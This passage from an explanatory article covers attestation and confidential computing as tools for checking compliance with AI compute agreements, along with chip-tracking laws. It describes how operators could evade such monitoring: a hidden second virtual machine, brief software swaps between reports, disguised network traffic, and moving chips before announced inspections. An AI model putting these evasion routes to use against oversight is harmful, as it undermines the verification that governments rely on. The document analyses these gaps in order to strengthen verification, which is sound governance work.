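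A scheme based on attestation could work as follows:

1. The inspector and the operator agree on a measuring program. Both read its source code and rebuild it, so both know its hash.
2. Each server runs the program in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU's and accelerators' reports show that the approved version started.
3. For each workload, the program records the model, inputs, outputs, chips and amount of computation. It replaces the model and data with hashes, signs the record and adds it to an append-only log.
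4. The operator declares what the data centre did over the same period.
5. A second program, which both sides have also inspected, compares the declaration with the log inside a TEE. It can also run the inspector's tests on the models. It then signs the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail".

The short answer in the last step protects the operator's model weights. A "pass" or "fail" carries one bit, and a 70-gigabyte model contains 560 billion, so even a malicious test could not leak the weights through its result. The TEE can also hide the test questions from the operator, who might otherwise train the model to pass the test.

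The UK's AI Security Institute has tried out the testing part in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. Baker and colleagues report that the institute used existing confidential computing to run safety evaluations. Such a pilot helps with the second question, but it can't show what the developer's other chips were doing.

### When 9,900 of 10,000 chips report

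Suppose an operator declares 10,000 accelerators and states that they only serve approved models. The inspector receives valid reports from 9,900 different chips.

| Chips | What the inspector can conclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 that reported | Each was working with a virtual machine that had started the approved program, if no key has leaked and the CPU and GPU reports belong together | Other work before or after the report |
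| 100 that did not | Nothing about their use | They are broken, in storage, sold, or training a forbidden model |
| Any that the operator did not declare | Nothing, not even whether they exist | Any number of chips doing any work |

How much the 100 silent chips matter depends on the limit that the inspector is enforcing. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a strict threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which comes from a draft treaty. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100 chips reach the threshold after

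10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Chips rarely sustain their full speed in training, and at 40% of it they would need about 289 days. The inspector therefore can't dismiss the missing 1%, but does have time to visit. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, beginning with a request for clarification and going on to focused investigations, temporary pauses and partial penalties.

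With more chips, there is less time to react:

| Chips available for undeclared work | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days |
| 400 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

The last row shows why the inspector needs continuous records. If the chips reported once a week, the operator could restart them all with other software, train for 28 hours, and restore the approved program before the next report. A fresh nonce wouldn't reveal the switch. The program would have to number and date its records, and the inspector would have to treat any gap as time when the chips were missing.

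Reports from all 10,000 chips would still leave a way to cheat. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. Because the two machines are isolated from each other, the approved program can't detect the second one. If the second machine had every accelerator for about 14 minutes a day, it would use 1% of the data centre's capacity and reach the threshold in the same 116 days.

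An inspector needs evidence from outside the data centre to detect undeclared chips. If the manufacturers' sales records showed that the operator had bought 10,400 chips, the inspector could ask about the 400 it hadn't declared, which could reach the threshold in 29 days. Sales records don't reveal chips that the operator obtained from smugglers or under another company's name.

### The case for and against TEEs

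Gloria Z wrote her analysis during a fellowship with the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligent AI. The analysis doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. She is more hopeful than the second virtual machine might suggest.

Her main reason is that companies such as Apple, Google and Meta already have a commercial motive to build most of the system for their private AI services. An auditor could request the same reports that a user's phone does and review the same software. Developers also would not have to wait for a new kind of chip or for faster mathematical proofs of which model ran.

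She also argues that regulators can prevent misuse while preserving privacy. An approved server program could pass every request through a safety filter and log how much computation it used without showing anyone the conversation. The auditor could check that the filter was running without reading what went through it.

However, she calls the gap between attesting one virtual machine and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan", and she knows of no settled design that closes it. She also worries that manufacturers control the signing keys, because a manufacturer could forge reports as easily as someone who stole the keys. Software flaws and incomplete measurements worry her less, because engineers know how to find and fix them, although that takes years of testing.

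The commercial argument is weaker for training than for answering requests. Companies have reason to perfect attestation for servers that run finished models, because private AI services need it to protect users' prompts. An inspector may care most about training across thousands of chips. Current hardware is least suited to that, because NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use. Gloria Z herself doubts that companies will pay for protection against a hostile state when their customers fear only a dishonest provider.

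### Checks that don't rely on the chip's word

Because the operator may have broken the chips' own protections, most proposals add evidence from other sources.

| Supplement | What it adds | How an operator might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Signs that someone has opened a server | Tamper before the inspector seals it, or attack through software |
| On-site inspection | A count of the chips and a look at the silent ones | Move chips out before a visit it knows about |
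| Network monitoring | Evidence of what the chips send each other | Disguise the traffic, or keep the work within one server |
| Power measurement | An estimate of the total work done | Hide a small workload within the margin of error |
| Re-running samples | Evidence that the records are true | Leave the forbidden work out of the records |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors use chips' unique identifiers to check that all the right chips are present. According to the paper, checking for tampering is easy if the chips are tamper-evident to begin with. Current accelerators have few features that reveal tampering, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture.

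Power measurement is good at revealing large discrepancies but can miss small ones. If all 10,000 chips draw about the same power, the 100 silent ones account for 1% of the total, so an estimate that may be off by 2% can't show whether they are running. The same estimate could easily reveal 3,000 undeclared chips in the building.

Network taps intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Baker and colleagues include "FlexHEGs" (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) in this group. Both sides could vet such a device, and operators could add some versions to existing machines, although the strongest would need new hardware around the chip. Taps conflict with confidential computing, because when Blackwell GPUs encrypt their traffic to keep out the data centre's staff, a tap can't read it without the keys either. It would then have to rely on the amount and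 timing of the traffic, which differ between training and answering requests.

An inspector could also limit the network. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests restricting the speed of connections between chips to separate permitted use of models from forbidden training. Servers training a model together normally exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 140 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, while a written answer takes a fraction of a second. This limit would also restrict chips that send no reports, but developers could weaken it with training methods that exchange updates less often.

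Re-running samples tests whether the records are true. The inspector picks records at random and repeats the work on a small cluster that both sides have secured. If a share f of the records is false and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the reported results are false, rerunning 100 random samples gives the inspector a 63% chance of catching at least one, and rerunning 300 gives a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are false, 300 samples give a 26% chance. A mismatch may be innocent, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The inspector has to tolerate these differences without setting the tolerance so wide that a different model would pass.

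Gloria Z also suggests surprise challenges that test what is in a GPU's memory. The inspector asks for a quick calculation using the declared weights, and a GPU that has another model loaded has to fetch those weights first. On the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested, loading 100 gigabytes would take about two seconds even without confidential mode. A deadline well below that would catch a GPU that had swapped out the whole model, but not one that was idle or had room for both models.

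Some of the most practical checks need no new technology. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which can also uncover hidden data centres. How well these work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues think operators will probably be able to get around the technical checks until research makes substantial progress.

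### Laws on where chips are

Lawmakers have so far focused on where chips are, which is easier to check than what they run. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes large-scale smuggling as a threat to US export controls and location checks as a key proposal for enforcing them.

One way to check where a chip is located is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A slower answer proves little, because a busy network can cause the same delay. The chip must also sign its answer with a key that nobody can copy. Otherwise a computer near the server could answer for a chip on another continent.

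The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use a mechanism for detecting diverted chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are facility inspections, company attestations and location signals. These attestations are a company's own statements, not cryptographic reports from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, recalls NVIDIA's staff telling him privately that the company could meet them.

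In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. An operator who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound and applies equally to the 100 silent chips.

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. The bill would require businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) traces some of the bill's language to the Chip Security Act. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

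NVIDIA had already expanded its own controls on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that newer cloud companies outside the United States must now install tracking software. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. It could help an inspector find a chip that had left its declared site, but it would not show whether a GPU still at that site was training a forbidden model.

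### Secrecy, chip makers and misuse

Developers may object that any monitoring puts their secrets at risk. Hashes and one-word results reduce that risk, but detailed measurements can raise it again. Gloria Z notes that performance counters would help an inspector estimate how much work a chip had done, yet researchers have used them to extract secrets from AMD's confidential virtual machines. An agreement would have to accept coarser measurements or let only a program that both sides trust read the counters.

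A more basic objection for a treaty partner is that a few companies make the chips and certify their keys. China would have little reason to trust a report that rests only on American manufacturers' signatures, and the United States would have the same doubt about Huawei. The parties could require evidence from manufacturers in different countries, or move to open chip designs. Baker and his co-authors suggest transferring the power to approve firmware from the manufacturer to the verifier, and scanning finished chips to compare their circuits with the published design. Transferring that power wouldn't reveal a back door in the circuits, and nobody has fully developed the scanning method. For chips already in use, separate devices that both sides have vetted look more promising.

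Monitoring could also give its controllers too much power. The draft treaty would allow its governing council to disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. Someone who misused this power could shut down a rival's hospitals and businesses. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action. They would also limit monitoring to work that uses thousands of chips for months, which would exempt small companies and university laboratories.

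A government might still try to turn the measuring program into a surveillance tool by updating it later. Attestation offers some defence, since users could refuse the update until independent experts had reviewed it. This only works if the program is public and users can choose their server, and a government intent on surveillance could prevent both.
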